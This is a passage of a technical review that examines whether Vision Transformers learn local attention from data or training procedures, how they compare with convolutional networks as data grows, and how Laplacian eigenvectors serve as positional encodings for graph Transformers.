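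An appendix to their paper reports that ViT-B/32, a smaller model with 86 million parameters and coarser patches, did learn local heads from ImageNet alone, so how much data is enough seems to depend on the model. Raghu and colleagues see this as support for a link between local heads and performance, because they consider ViT-B/32 about equally good whether it is trained on ImageNet or JFT-300M. In the original experiments by Dosovitskiy and colleagues, however, JFT-300M raised its ImageNet accuracy from 73.4% to 80.7%, a smaller gain than ViT-L/16's (76.5% to 87.1%) but not a negligible one.

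JFT-300M also has about 18,000 classes to ImageNet's 1,000, so the extra local heads could partly be due to its finer labels and not just its size. Training on random subsets of JFT-300M is a cleaner test of size. Raghu and colleagues did this, but they compared the layers' outputs, not their attention distances. With 3% of the images, about 9 million, the lower layers produced outputs very similar to those of a model trained on the full data set. The higher layers needed much more data, especially in the larger model. If attention follows the same pattern, large models may need several million images to learn local heads, but not hundreds of millions.

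To find out what the local heads compute, Raghu and colleagues ordered the heads in the first ViT layer by attention distance and compared groups of them with the early layers of a convolutional ResNet. They used centered kernel alignment, which measures how closely the pattern of similarities between images in one set of outputs matches the pattern in another. The most local heads were the most similar to the ResNet layers, and similarity fell steadily as attention distance grew.

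This is good evidence that local and global heads compute different features, but weaker evidence that the local heads act as convolutions over neighbouring patches. Early ResNet layers combine pixels from a small area, which may fit inside a single patch, so a head that attends only to its own patch could also resemble those layers.

Local information can also persist without local heads. Each ViT layer has a skip connection that adds its result to the token's old vector, so the token keeps the information it already had. Raghu and colleagues measured how strongly each input pixel influences the token at the centre of the image. Even in layers with global attention, the token depended heavily on its own patch. This dependence was much weaker when they measured the attention output before the skip connection added the old vector.

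Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *ViT-P*, also found that local heads become rarer with less data. They pre-trained ViT-Base models on data sets of different sizes, then trained each one further on CIFAR. Even the model pre-trained on ImageNet had no local heads in its first two layers. Longer training did not change the pattern, so stopping too early was not the cause. Raghu and colleagues did find local heads in ViT-B/32. The training recipe or the extra training on CIFAR could explain the difference.

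Chen and colleagues then biased the heads towards local attention at the start of training. They assigned each head a window, from 3 × 3 patches up to the whole image, and added −100 to the attention scores of all patches outside it. This penalty worked almost as a mask at first but shrank towards zero during training. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 76.5% to 80.6%, and to 83.2% when pairs of patches with the same offset shared one bias.

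By the end of training, the penalties were close to zero, yet the model still had more local heads than an ordinary ViT. The learned scores must by then have been producing most of the locality that the penalties had first imposed. The small data set was enough for the model to keep a good local solution but not to find one from a random start, as in the experiment where Li and colleagues converted a convolutional network into attention.

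### Local heads without more data

In *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026) kept the data set fixed and changed the training procedure. Their ViT has only 2.4 million parameters, with eight layers of eight heads, and cuts each image into an 8 × 8 grid. They trained it from scratch on CIFAR-100, using 40,000 images for training and 10,000 to decide when to stop training.

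The basic procedure only crops and flips the images at random. The modern one adds three common techniques. AutoAugment varies the images' colour and geometry. Label smoothing trains the model to be slightly less than certain of the correct class. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one training image over part of another and mixes the labels in proportion to area. If part of a truck image covers a quarter of a cat image, the target becomes 75% cat and 25% truck.

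Santiago Toledo and Martínez tried all eight combinations. The table gives the distance of the most local head in each model as a fraction of the longest distance on the grid.

| CutMix | AutoAugment | Label smoothing | Lowest head distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0.316 | 48.5% |
| No | No | Yes | 0.315 | 49.2% |
| No | Yes | No | 0.254 | 55.2% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.210 | 55.6% |
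| Yes | No | No | 0.021 | 55.1% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.024 | 55.1% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.009 | 60.3% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.008 | 63.4% |

The lowest distance is at most 0.024 with CutMix and at least 0.210 without it. CutMix alone and AutoAugment alone improve accuracy by almost the same amount, but only CutMix produces a very local head.

Santiago Toledo and Martínez attribute the effect to the need to classify from part of an image, which they say pushes early layers to extract information from small neighbourhoods. This is plausible because nearby patches are more likely than distant ones to come from the same original image. They did not test the explanation against alternatives, for example by covering the rectangles with grey instead of another image.

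They also conclude that AutoAugment has no independent effect on locality, but the table suggests it has one, though smaller than CutMix's. Adding AutoAugment lowers the distance in all four pairs of otherwise identical conditions. They trained each model only once, so it is hard to say how much of this is chance. The gap between the models with and without CutMix is probably too large to be due to chance.

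The effect was much weaker on the other two data sets. On CIFAR-10, the full modern procedure lowered the minimum from 0.317 to 0.199. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 images in 200 classes, it fell from 0.301 to 0.244, with simple colour changes in place of AutoAugment. Both models used CutMix, but their most local heads attended about as far as those of the CIFAR-100 models trained without it. The strong result therefore comes from one small model trained on one data set.

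The result still shows that a ViT can develop a very local head without millions of images. CutMix arguably adds data by creating new combinations of images, but AutoAugment also adds variety and had a far smaller effect on attention. This suggests that what the extra examples require of the model matters more than their number.

The experiment does not refute Raghu and colleagues' result for models over a hundred times larger. One possible explanation for both results is that a large model can memorise a small data set using information from anywhere in the image, and that either more data or CutMix makes this harder. However, Chen and colleagues say that DeiT, a ViT with a data-efficient training recipe, did not develop local attention when trained on CIFAR. If that model used CutMix, as the standard DeiT recipe does, then CutMix is not always enough for local attention to appear.

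### What a very short distance means

A head with an average distance of 0.008 can gather little information from neighbouring patches, unlike a typical convolution. The longest distance on an 8 × 8 grid is $7\sqrt{2}$, or 9.9 patch widths, so an adjacent patch lies at 1/9.9 = 0.101. Since every other patch is at least that far away, at most 0.008/0.101, or 8%, of the head's attention can go to other patches. At least 92% must stay on the starting patch.

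Santiago Toledo and Martínez describe this head as concentrating nearly all its attention on a few adjacent patches, but the arithmetic rules this out. A head in which each patch attends only to itself moves no information between patches. It only applies a matrix to each patch's vector, which the small network after each attention layer can largely do already.

A 3 × 3 convolution includes one head of this kind, but it also needs four heads at a distance of 0.101 and four at 0.143. All the first-layer heads in the CIFAR-100 model became more local, so some may attend to neighbours, but the published minimum cannot show whether they do.

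Entropy helps to separate some of the possibilities. It measures how widely a head spreads its attention:

$$H = -\frac{1}{N\ln N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_{ij}\ln w_{ij}.$$

It is 0 if each patch attends to a single patch, and 1 if each patch attends equally to all patches. The following table gives both measures for some simple patterns on the 8 × 8 grid.

| Where each patch attends | Distance | Entropy |
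|---|---|---|
| Only to itself | 0 | 0 |
| Only to its left neighbour | 0.10 | 0 |
| Equally to the 3 × 3 window around it | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| 76% to itself, the rest evenly over the image | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| Equally to the four patches at the centre of the image | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Equally to all patches | 0.42 | 1 |

Three of these patterns have the same distance, 0.10, but differ in entropy. The most local head in the CIFAR-100 model has an entropy of 0.047, roughly equivalent to each patch dividing its attention equally among 1.2 patches. This is consistent with each patch attending almost entirely to itself.

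In the pattern aimed at the centre of the image, every patch attends to the same place, so attention is not local. The pattern's distance is still well below that of even attention, and close to the minimum of 0.316 under the basic procedure. Moderate reductions in distance are therefore hard to interpret. In *Growing to See*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) use a third measure, the normalised mutual information between the attending patch and the attended one, which detects this pattern. It is 0 if all patches attend to the same places, and 1 if each attends to a different single patch.

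Even the three measures together cannot identify a convolution. Suppose that one head always attends to the left neighbour, while another attends to whichever neighbour is brightest. Both have a distance of about 0.10 and an entropy of 0, but only the first uses a fixed offset. To see the difference, we can average the attention weights for each offset $\delta$ over all patches and images:

$$m(\delta) = \text{average of } w_{i,\,i+\delta}.$$

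The head that always attends to the left has a single peak in this map, while the other head spreads its weight over several neighbours. Nine heads with peaks at the nine different offsets of a 3 × 3 window would be good evidence of a convolution. Attention distances alone cannot show whether the local heads in models trained on JFT-300M form such a grid, as Cordonnier and colleagues' heads did on CIFAR-10.

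### Newer vision models

Recent measurements suggest that the first layers are not always the most local. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues trained ViT-L/16 models on ImageNet without labels, using MAE and DINOv3. MAE hides three quarters of the patches and trains the model to reconstruct them. DINOv3 trains a network to match the outputs of a slowly updated copy of itself on different crops of the same image.

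In Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues' standard DINOv3 model, attention was most local around layer 11 of 24. Attention there also depended strongly on which patch was attending, so the short distance was not due to all patches attending to the centre. Raghu and colleagues had found no local heads in the lowest layers of a ViT-L/16 trained on ImageNet with labels. The two results are compatible because they concern different depths, and because Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues report averages over all the heads in a layer, which can hide a few local ones. Still, the DINOv3 result shows that a large model can develop more local attention at some depths from ImageNet alone.

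The training method may again be part of the reason. DINOv3 gives the network small crops, each covering 5% to 32% of an image, and trains it to match the output that a copy of the network produces for much larger crops. Like CutMix, this rewards a model for recognising an image from part of it.

The order in which layers are trained also affects the depth at which a network learns local attention. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues trained other models that started with four layers and grew to 24 by copying existing ones. The data and final architecture were the same, but the local stage in DINOv3 moved forward to around layers 3 to 6. In MAE, attention alternated between global and local in a four-layer cycle, matching the number of layers added at each step.

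How position enters the model could also help explain why local attention can appear so late. DINOv3 applies a rotary encoding in every layer, while its predecessors DINO and DINOv2 add learned position vectors once, at the input. *What DINO saw* (2026) tested how well a patch's coordinates can be read from each layer's output. This positional information weakened with depth in DINO and DINOv2 but strengthened in DINOv3. The middle layers of DINOv3 may therefore be better able to attend by position, though nobody has shown that this causes the local stage.

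Heads seem to differ less in the later layers of a ViT than in the early ones. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) compared heads in blocks 6 to 11 of four models. In the ViT-B version of DINOv3, two groups of heads differed in average attention distance by 0.87 patches. This was 41% of the largest difference between any two heads, which was therefore only about two patches.

High-resolution images expose a further weakness of mean attention distance. In *MEROS*, Yu, Xue and colleagues (2026) examined DINOv3-B on five photographs at 2,048 × 2,048 pixels, or 16,384 patches each. They divided each image into tiles of 16 × 16 patches, each containing 1.6% of the patches, and measured how much attention each patch gave to its own tile. In layers 6 and 11, the tile typically received 6% to 16% of the attention. Patches outside the tile received 72% to 90%, and most of the remainder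 went to the class token and similar global tokens.

A patch in the same tile received 4 to 14 times as much attention as one outside it, but there were 63 times as many patches outside. The heads therefore clearly preferred nearby patches but still gave most of their attention to patches outside the tile, so their mean attention distance would be large and would not show the preference. The figures somewhat understate local attention, because a patch at the edge of a tile has close neighbours in the next tile.

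Yu and colleagues also tested how precisely models need to attend to distant patches. They kept attention within each tile exact and estimated the rest from a fixed random sample, weighted to represent the whole. Across 17 tests that required models to divide images into labelled regions, the faster version of this method lowered the score by a median of only 0.17 percentage points. Most distant patches thus seem to matter as part of a rough summary of the image.

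## Images: whether convolutional networks keep an advantage as data grows

If Transformers can learn locality from data, any advantage convolutional networks have should shrink as the training set grows. Researchers have mostly tested this by comparing accuracy.

### The crossover of 2020

Dosovitskiy and colleagues pre-trained Vision Transformers on three data sets, trained each model further on ImageNet, and measured its accuracy there.

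| Pre-training data | Images | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 77.9% | 76.5% | not reported |
| ImageNet-21k | 14 million | 84.0% | 85.2% | 85.1% |
| JFT-300M | 303 million | 84.2% | 87.1% | 88.0% |

The Transformers trained on ImageNet alone scored a few percentage points below ResNets of similar size, but they overtook the ResNets when trained on the two larger data sets. Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias".

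A second test varied only the number of images, using random subsets of JFT-300M. ViT-B/32 did much worse than a ResNet50 that used similar compute when both were trained on 9 million images, but better with 90 million or more. A larger pair, ViT-L/16 and ResNet152x2, followed the same pattern. The researchers deliberately added no extra protection against memorising the smaller subsets, and the Transformers memorised more than the ResNets did.

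"An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words" also compares how much compute ResNets and Vision Transformers (ViTs) use when pre-trained on the full JFT-300M. A ResNet50 reached 77.5% on ImageNet after 50 exaFLOPs of pre-training (one exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations), and ViT-B/32 reached 80.7% after 55. The largest ResNet needed 3,306 exaFLOPs to reach 87.2%, while ViT-L/16 needed 1,567 to reach 87.1%. Averaged over five test sets, the Transformers needed between a quarter and a half of the ResNets' compute for the same performance.

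These results are now dated because they compare one Transformer design with one older convolutional design under one style of training, and researchers soon improved on all three.

### A better training recipe

Two months later, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020) introduced DeiT in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*. They trained DeiT-B, which has the same architecture as ViT-B/16, on ImageNet alone. Their recipe relies heavily on altered images. Besides CutMix, it uses random changes of colour and geometry, blends of two whole images, and random erasing of rectangles. It also puts several altered copies of the same image into each batch and skips layers at random during training.

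At a resolution of 384 × 384 pixels, this recipe raised accuracy from 77.9% to 83.1%. Pre-training the same architecture on 14 million images instead of 1.3 million had raised it to 84.0%, so the recipe gained 5.2 of those 6.1 points without any new photographs. With the least effective mix of alterations that Touvron and colleagues tried, accuracy was 76.7%.

Convolutional networks benefit from better training too. RegNetY-16GF, a convolutional network about the same size as DeiT-B (84 million parameters to 86 million), reached 82.9% accuracy with a similar training recipe at 224 × 224 pixels. DeiT-B reached 81.8% at that resolution. Trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, RegNetY-16GF scored 98.0% and DeiT-B scored 97.5%. Convolution still helped on these smaller data sets, but by about a point or less.

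The number of images Transformers need to catch up with convolutional networks thus depends on how researchers train them. The range of 9 to 90 million comes from one pair of models and one training recipe, so we can't treat it as a general threshold for learning visual structure.

### Stronger convolutional networks

The Transformers' lead on very large data sets also depended on which convolutional networks they were compared with. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, point out that many papers had used weak baselines, typically the original ResNet. They instead pre-trained NFNets, a purely convolutional family from about the same time as the first Vision Transformers. The data set, JFT-4B, has about 4 billion labelled images in 30,000 classes.

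They then trained the networks further on ImageNet and compared the results with published ones for Transformers. The compute figures below are in core hours on TPU-v4, a Google chip for machine learning.

| Model | Type | Pre-training cost | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
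| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

The NFNet reached 90.4% when fine-tuning used several altered copies of each image. ImageNet has 50,000 validation images, so the sampling error of a score near 90% is about 0.13 points. Differences of about that size are weak evidence of which model is better.

The compute comparison is less exact than the table suggests. The Transformers had trained on a different version of the data, JFT-3B, and on older chips, so Smith and colleagues estimated their TPU-v4 hours from measured training speeds. The NFNets were also optimised for TPU-v4. On the older TPU-v3, NFNet-F7+ would need about 250,000 core hours (the paper prints "250", presumably meaning thousands), while ViT-g/14 took 210,000 and SoViT-400m/14 took 230,000. Which family needs less compute therefore depends on the chip, but the gap on both chips is well below the factor of two to four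 from 2020. Much of that earlier gap was probably due to the ResNets' design and training rather than to convolution itself.

*Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) found a similar convergence in how well networks match the primate visual system. ResNets and EfficientNets, both convolutional, matched it well even before training. Models with weaker inductive biases needed more data to match it equally well, but extensive training on larger data sets reduced the differences.

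### When convolution stops helping and when it hurts

If a Transformer catches up with a convolutional network, convolution may have stopped helping because the Transformer has learned what it needed from the data. Both models then approach the same error. If convolution's fixed windows exclude something useful, convolution hurts, and the convolutional network's error levels off at a higher value or falls more slowly than the Transformer's. Joshi's claim that Transformers can learn the missing structure requires only that they catch up.

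A made-up example shows why a tie at one data size can't distinguish these cases. Suppose a Transformer trained on $n$ million images has an error of $10 + 40/\sqrt{n}$ percent. One convolutional network has an error of $10 + 20/\sqrt{n}$ percent, and another has $12 + 20/\sqrt{n}$ percent.

| Images | Transformer | Convolutional, same limit | Convolutional, worse limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 50% | 30% | 32% |
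| 100 million | 14% | 12% | 14% |
| 10 billion | 10.4% | 10.2% | 12.2% |

The part of the error that more data can remove has the same scaling exponent, 1/2, for all three models. The Transformer never overtakes the first convolutional network, although the gap becomes negligible. It ties with the second at 100 million images and has lower error beyond that. To show that convolution hurts, researchers would need to find a Transformer lead that persists or grows beyond the crossover when both families are trained equally well.

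The 2020 results seemed to show that convolution hurts at large scale, since the ResNets levelled off sooner than the Transformers. Smith and colleagues later weakened that interpretation by finding that the NFNets' error on held-out images kept falling as a power law in compute, with no clear plateau up to 110,000 core hours. A plateau could still appear with more compute, but for image classification the evidence better supports the view that convolution stops helping than the view that it hurts.

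The evidence that convolution can hurt is stronger for language. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained about 100 models across ten architectures, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. They trained every model on the same body of text for the same number of steps, so parameters and compute varied but the amount of data did not. One architecture, LConv, uses lightweight convolutions, which combine nearby words with a sliding window. The table compares LConv with a Transformer on loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, and on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests.

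| Size | Transformer loss | LConv loss | Transformer SuperGLUE | LConv SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 2.47 | 2.50 | 56.9 | 51.3 |
| Base | 1.75 | 1.95 | 74.0 | 63.6 |
| Large | 1.61 | 1.76 | 78.3 | 65.6 |
| XL | 1.49 | 1.75 | 81.5 | 64.1 |

The smallest models had nearly the same loss, but the largest differed by 0.26. The largest LConv model had 2.3 billion parameters to the Transformer's 2.9 billion, though it used about 20% more computation per pass. The largest LConv model also scored lower on SuperGLUE than the next smaller one.

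The language result does not carry over directly to vision. Tay and colleagues note that SuperGLUE tasks generally require a model to relate separate pieces of text, and that convolutions are poorly suited to this. Local windows may be less limiting for photographs, because neighbouring pixels are closely related and a deep stack of windows eventually covers the whole image.

An architecture that mixes attention and convolution fell behind by less. The Evolved Transformer, designed by an automated search, had a slightly lower loss than the ordinary Transformer at the smallest size (2.45) but a slightly higher one at the largest (1.55 compared with 1.49). The ordinary Transformer scaled best of all the architectures, but it also had positional hints, because it used T5's learned biases for the distance between words. The results are therefore evidence against the hard constraint but not against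 hints.

### Making every pixel a token

The standard Vision Transformer still has some locality built in, because it combines the 256 neighbouring pixels of each patch into one vector. In *An Image is Worth More Than 16×16 Patches*, Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024) removed this remaining locality by making every pixel a token. The position vectors started with random values, so the architecture contained no information about which pixels were neighbours. They compared this model with Transformers of the same size that used patches of 2 × 2 pixels.

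| Task and model | Image size | 2 × 2 patches | Single pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ViT-S | 32 × 32 | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B | 28 × 28 | 75.7% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet, ViT-L | 28 × 28 | 75.6% | 76.9% |
| Flower species, ViT-S | 32 × 32 | 45.8% | 46.3% |
| Depth estimation, ViT-S (error) | 48 × 64 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

The pixel model did better on every task, including depth estimation, which depends on spatial relationships. It also did slightly better after pre-training with MAE on CIFAR-100, scoring 87.7% against 87.4%. In image generation, it lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of how much generated images differ from real ones, from 4.16 to 4.05. However, the generator worked on a compressed version of each image, with a grid eight times smaller in each direction, so each of its "pixels" already represented a small area of the image.

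These results show that a Transformer can work without patches, even on a data set as small as CIFAR-100. They don't show that it can match a convolutional network, because Nguyen and colleagues compared it only with other Transformers. They also don't show that locality limited the patch models, because the pixel model performs much more computation on each image. Single pixels give four times as many tokens as 2 × 2 patches and 16 times as many pairs of tokens.

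The training images may also have supplied some of the missing information about locality, because the ImageNet procedure included CutMix, which pastes in rectangles that keep most neighbouring pixels together.

The main obstacle to treating each pixel as a token is the amount of computation. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels but only 196 patches of the usual size. Attention among all pixels would involve about 65,000 times as many pairs as attention among patches, which is why the ImageNet experiments used images of 28 × 28 pixels. If the number of tokens is fixed at 196, single pixels are the worst choice, because the image has to shrink to 14 × 14 pixels. With full-size images and ordinary patches, ViT-B reached 82.8%, well above any of the pixel models.

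Another experiment shows how much the ordinary model relies on its patches. Nguyen and colleagues swapped the same pairs of pixels in every image before cutting it into patches. After 25,000 swaps, which moved almost every pixel, ViT-B's accuracy fell from 82.8% to 57.6%. Removing the position vectors lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points. They suggest that the swaps do more than destroy locality. A Vision Transformer applies the same matrix to every patch, which makes sense only if the pixels in each patch have the same arrangement, and the swaps give each patch a different one. A pixel model avoids this problem because it applies its matrix to one pixel at a time.

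### What Perceiver IO found

*Perceiver IO*, which Joshi cites for the claim about learning, also reports results on individual pixels. The model can process all 50,176 of them because most of its layers work on a much smaller internal array.

Trained on ImageNet alone, the model reached 72.7% accuracy with learned position vectors and 79.0% with Fourier features, which are sines and cosines of each pixel's two coordinates. Adding a convolution stage before the attention raised the Fourier-feature result to 82.1%. The gain from Fourier features clearly supports Joshi's point that positional hints help, since 1.3 million images were not enough for the model to make up for the missing coordinates by itself.

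A larger version, pre-trained on JFT-300M, reached 84.5% with Fourier features and 86.4% when the convolution stage was added. The benefit of convolution thus fell from 3.1 points to 1.9, but there were also fewer errors left to remove. Convolution removed about 15% of the errors without JFT-300M and 12% with it, so most of its relative benefit remained after training on over 200 times as many images. The smaller version has about 48 million parameters and the larger one about 212 million, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of data.

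A direct test of learning from scale would be to pre-train the model with learned positions on JFT-300M and check whether it catches up with the Fourier version. The paper doesn't report this test, so its experiments support the part of Joshi's claim about positional hints much better than the part about scale.

Learned position vectors did not hurt the original Vision Transformer's accuracy. In the test with five labelled images per class, Dosovitskiy and colleagues obtained 64.2% with ordinary learned vectors, 64.0% with separate vectors for rows and columns, and 64.0% with relative positions. They suggest that a 14 × 14 grid is small enough for the model to learn its layout easily with any of these encodings. Perceiver IO has 256 times as many positions to learn, so a positional hint may matter more as the number of tokens grows, even if the amount of training data stays the same.

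### Adding structure that training can undo

In *ConViT*, the first ten of twelve layers start with convolution-like heads, each of which attends mainly to one nearby offset. Each head computes two sets of attention weights, $c_{ij}$ from content and $p_{ij}$ from position, and mixes them:

$$w_{ij} = (1-g)\,c_{ij} + g\,p_{ij}, \qquad g = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda}}.$$

The parameter $\lambda$ starts at 1, so position initially determines about 73% of the attention. Training can lower $\lambda$ until content determines nearly all of it.

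The researchers mixed content and position after the softmax because the large positional scores drowned out the content when the two were added before it. With the scores added before the softmax, the convolutional start helped early in training but reduced performance later.

ConViT was more accurate than DeiT on the full ImageNet, so its soft bias still helped at 1.3 million images. The researchers also trained both models on fractions of ImageNet and found the bias especially effective when data were scarce. This fits earlier experiments by Li and by Chen, in which a convolutional or local start helped on the much smaller CIFAR-100.

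Hybrid models keep a convolutional network in front of the Transformer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained several on JFT-300M. A small hybrid reached 84.9% accuracy on ImageNet after 106 exaFLOPs of compute, while ViT-B/16 reached 84.2% after 224. The advantage vanished for larger models. ViT-L/16 and its hybrid version both reached 87.1%, and the hybrid used slightly more compute. Both comparisons used the same amount of data, so the benefit of convolution can also shrink when only model size and compute grow.

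This differs from Perceiver IO, where convolution still helped after training on the same JFT-300M images. One possible reason is that the Vision Transformer's patches already combine neighbouring pixels, which leaves less for a convolution stage to add.

A convolutional network can also pass on some of its inductive bias by acting as a teacher. Touvron and colleagues used distillation to train DeiT, a Transformer, to predict both the true labels and a teacher's labels. With a convolutional teacher that was 80.0% accurate, the student reached 82.7%. With a more accurate Transformer teacher, at 81.8%, the student reached only 81.9%. They think the convolutional teacher's inductive bias probably explains the difference, but say this is hard to establish formally. The student did classify images more like the convolutional network than a DeiT trained without a teacher did, but we would expect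 a student to resemble its teacher in any case.

The student reached 85.2% accuracy when trained longer on ImageNet alone with a convolutional teacher. The same architecture had reached 84.2% after pre-training on JFT-300M, so a good training recipe and a convolutional teacher more than made up for the lack of 300 million extra images.

### Both families in recent models

*A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) combined many known design improvements in ConvNeXt, a pure convolutional network that competed with leading Transformers on several vision tests. The Transformers it mainly targeted, such as Swin, are hierarchical, so they had already regained some of the structure of convolutional networks.

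The DINOv3 models include both Transformers and convolutional networks. *DINOv3* (2025) reports state-of-the-art results on a wide range of vision tasks without further training of the image network. According to *UltraBench 2* (2026), the developers trained a 7-billion-parameter model without labels on 1.689 billion images from Instagram, then distilled it into smaller Vision Transformers and ConvNeXts. The large model is a Vision Transformer, so the ConvNeXts were distilled from a Transformer, whereas DeiT used a convolutional network to train a Transformer.

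*Rethinking Feature Conditioning for Robust Forged Media Detection* (2026) uses DINOv3's ConvNeXt versions, which have 29 to 198 million parameters, and describes them as efficient networks for on-device use. Convolution therefore still has practical value when computing power is limited. But comparing DINOv3's small Transformers with its ConvNeXts would mainly test how well each imitates the same teacher. It would not show how much data each family needs to learn visual structure for itself, which the NFNet experiments show more directly.

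DINOv3 also shows that more scale does not always improve spatial information. According to *UltraBench 2*, the outputs for individual patches get worse when larger models train for a long time. Tasks such as dividing an image into labelled regions depend on these outputs. Even with 1.7 billion images, the developers had to add a training objective to preserve this spatial detail. The objective, Gram anchoring, reduced the problem by keeping the similarities among a model's patch outputs close to those of a teacher.

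## How a graph is turned into positional hints

A Vision Transformer can learn one position vector for each place in its grid because patch 15 lies directly below patch 1 in every image. Graphs have no such canonical grid, as Ying and colleagues note. Atom 15 of one molecule has no relation to atom 15 of another. A model that used these arbitrary node numbers would have to learn that every numbering of a graph describes the same graph. Dwivedi, Luu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Graph Neural Networks with Learnable Structural and Positional Representations* that a graph with $n$ nodes has $n!$ numberings, which is about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ for a molecule of 20 atoms.

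Designers therefore derive the hints from the edges of each graph. Porras-Valenzuela, Shang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Size-Transferability of Graph Transformers with Convolutional Positional Encodings* that only the positional encoder depends on the graph in a Transformer with unmasked attention. Attention cannot use graph information that the encoder leaves out unless the node features happen to reveal it.

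### Laplacian eigenvectors

One way to give nodes coordinates is to assign similar numbers to neighbours. Dwivedi and Bresson (2020), in *A Generalization of Transformer Networks to Graphs*, do this with the eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian. Let $A$ be the adjacency matrix, with $A_{ij} = 1$ if nodes $i$ and $j$ share an edge and 0 otherwise. Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of the nodes' degrees, or numbers of neighbours. The Laplacian is $L = D - A$, and for the four-node path it is

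$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 & 2 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If each node $i$ has a number $x_i$, the Laplacian measures how much these numbers differ between neighbours:

$$x^\top L x = \sum_{\text{edges } (i,j)} (x_i - x_j)^2.$$

An eigenvector $\phi$ is a vector that $L$ only rescales, so that $L\phi = \lambda\phi$. If $\phi$ has length 1, its eigenvalue $\lambda$ equals the sum above, so a small eigenvalue means that neighbours have similar numbers. The smallest eigenvalue is 0, and its eigenvector gives every node the same number, which says nothing about position. The next eigenvalue on the path is 0.59, with the eigenvector

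$$\phi = (0.65,\ 0.27,\ -0.27,\ -0.65).$$

The second eigenvector works as a coordinate along the path. The remaining two, (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5) and (0.27, −0.65, 0.65, −0.27), vary faster from node to node. On a path, the entries follow cosine waves. *Pure Transformers are Powerful Graph Learners* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) therefore describes Laplacian eigenvectors as a generalisation of the sine and cosine encoding in the original Transformer.

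Dwivedi and Bresson use a normalised Laplacian, $I - D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$, and take the $k$ eigenvectors with the smallest non-zero eigenvalues. On the path, the first of these is (0.58, 0.41, −0.41, −0.58). Each node's $k$ entries form its encoding. A learned matrix converts the encoding to the width of the token vectors, and the model adds the result to the node's features.

A single eigenvector is a poor guide for attention. If the score is the product of two nodes' entries, node 2 scores node 1 at 0.18 but itself at only 0.07. With all the eigenvectors, however, attention can recover the edges exactly, because

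$$\sum_k \lambda_k\, \phi_k(i)\, \phi_k(j) = L_{ij}.$$

Suppose the score is this sum multiplied by −20. Neighbours then score 20, other nodes score 0, and the node itself scores −20 times its degree. After the softmax, nearly all the attention goes to the neighbours. *Principled Latent Diffusion for Graphs via Laplacian Autoencoders* (2026) calls encodings "adjacency-identifying" if attention can rebuild the adjacency matrix from them in this way. The eigenvalues differ from graph to graph, so fixed matrices $Q$ and $K$ cannot supply the factors $\lambda_k$. The paper's encoding therefore combines the eigenvectors with their eigenvalues in a small learned network.

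### The arbitrary sign

If $\phi$ is an eigenvector, so is $-\phi$, and the software that computes it may return either. Node 1 of the path could get 0.65 one time and −0.65 the next. With ten eigenvectors, the same graph has 1,024 equally valid encodings.

Dwivedi and Bresson flip the signs at random during training, so the model learns to treat all versions alike. *Aligning Transformers with Weisfeiler-Leman* (2024) also draws a random sign for each eigenvector. *Sign and Basis Invariant Networks for Spectral Graph Representation Learning* (2022) introduced SignNet, which enforces the invariance in the encoder by passing both $\phi$ and $-\phi$ through the same network and adding the outputs. A companion network, BasisNet, handles eigenvectors that share an eigenvalue, as two do on a ring of four nodes. Any rotation of such a pair is equally valid, so the ambiguity is larger than a sign.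 *Laplacian Canonization* (2023) tries to resolve both ambiguities before training by choosing a standard version of the eigenvectors.

Multiplying two entries of the same eigenvector also avoids the problem, since flipping the sign changes both factors and leaves the product the same. *Understanding Truncated Positional Encodings for Graph Neural Networks* (Flora, Black and colleagues, 2026) studies encodings that sum $\phi(i)\phi(j)$ over all eigenvectors with the same eigenvalue. The sum does not depend on the choice of signs or rotation. On the path, the first useful eigenvector gives 0.43 for an end node paired with itself and −0.43 for the two ends paired with each other.

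If the encoding describes single nodes, removing the sign makes the two ends of the path indistinguishable. Reversing the path leaves its edges unchanged and swaps nodes 1 and 4, so any rule based on the graph alone must give both ends the same code. The eigenvector separates them only because the software picks an arbitrary sign. Srinivasan and Ribeiro (2019), in *On the Equivalence between Positional Node Embeddings and Structural Graph Representations*, compare the relationship between positional embeddings and structural representations to that between samples and a distribution. With a random sign, each end gets 0.65 half the time and −0.65 the other half, so the two ends have the same distribution even though every sample gives them different values.

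### Position and structure

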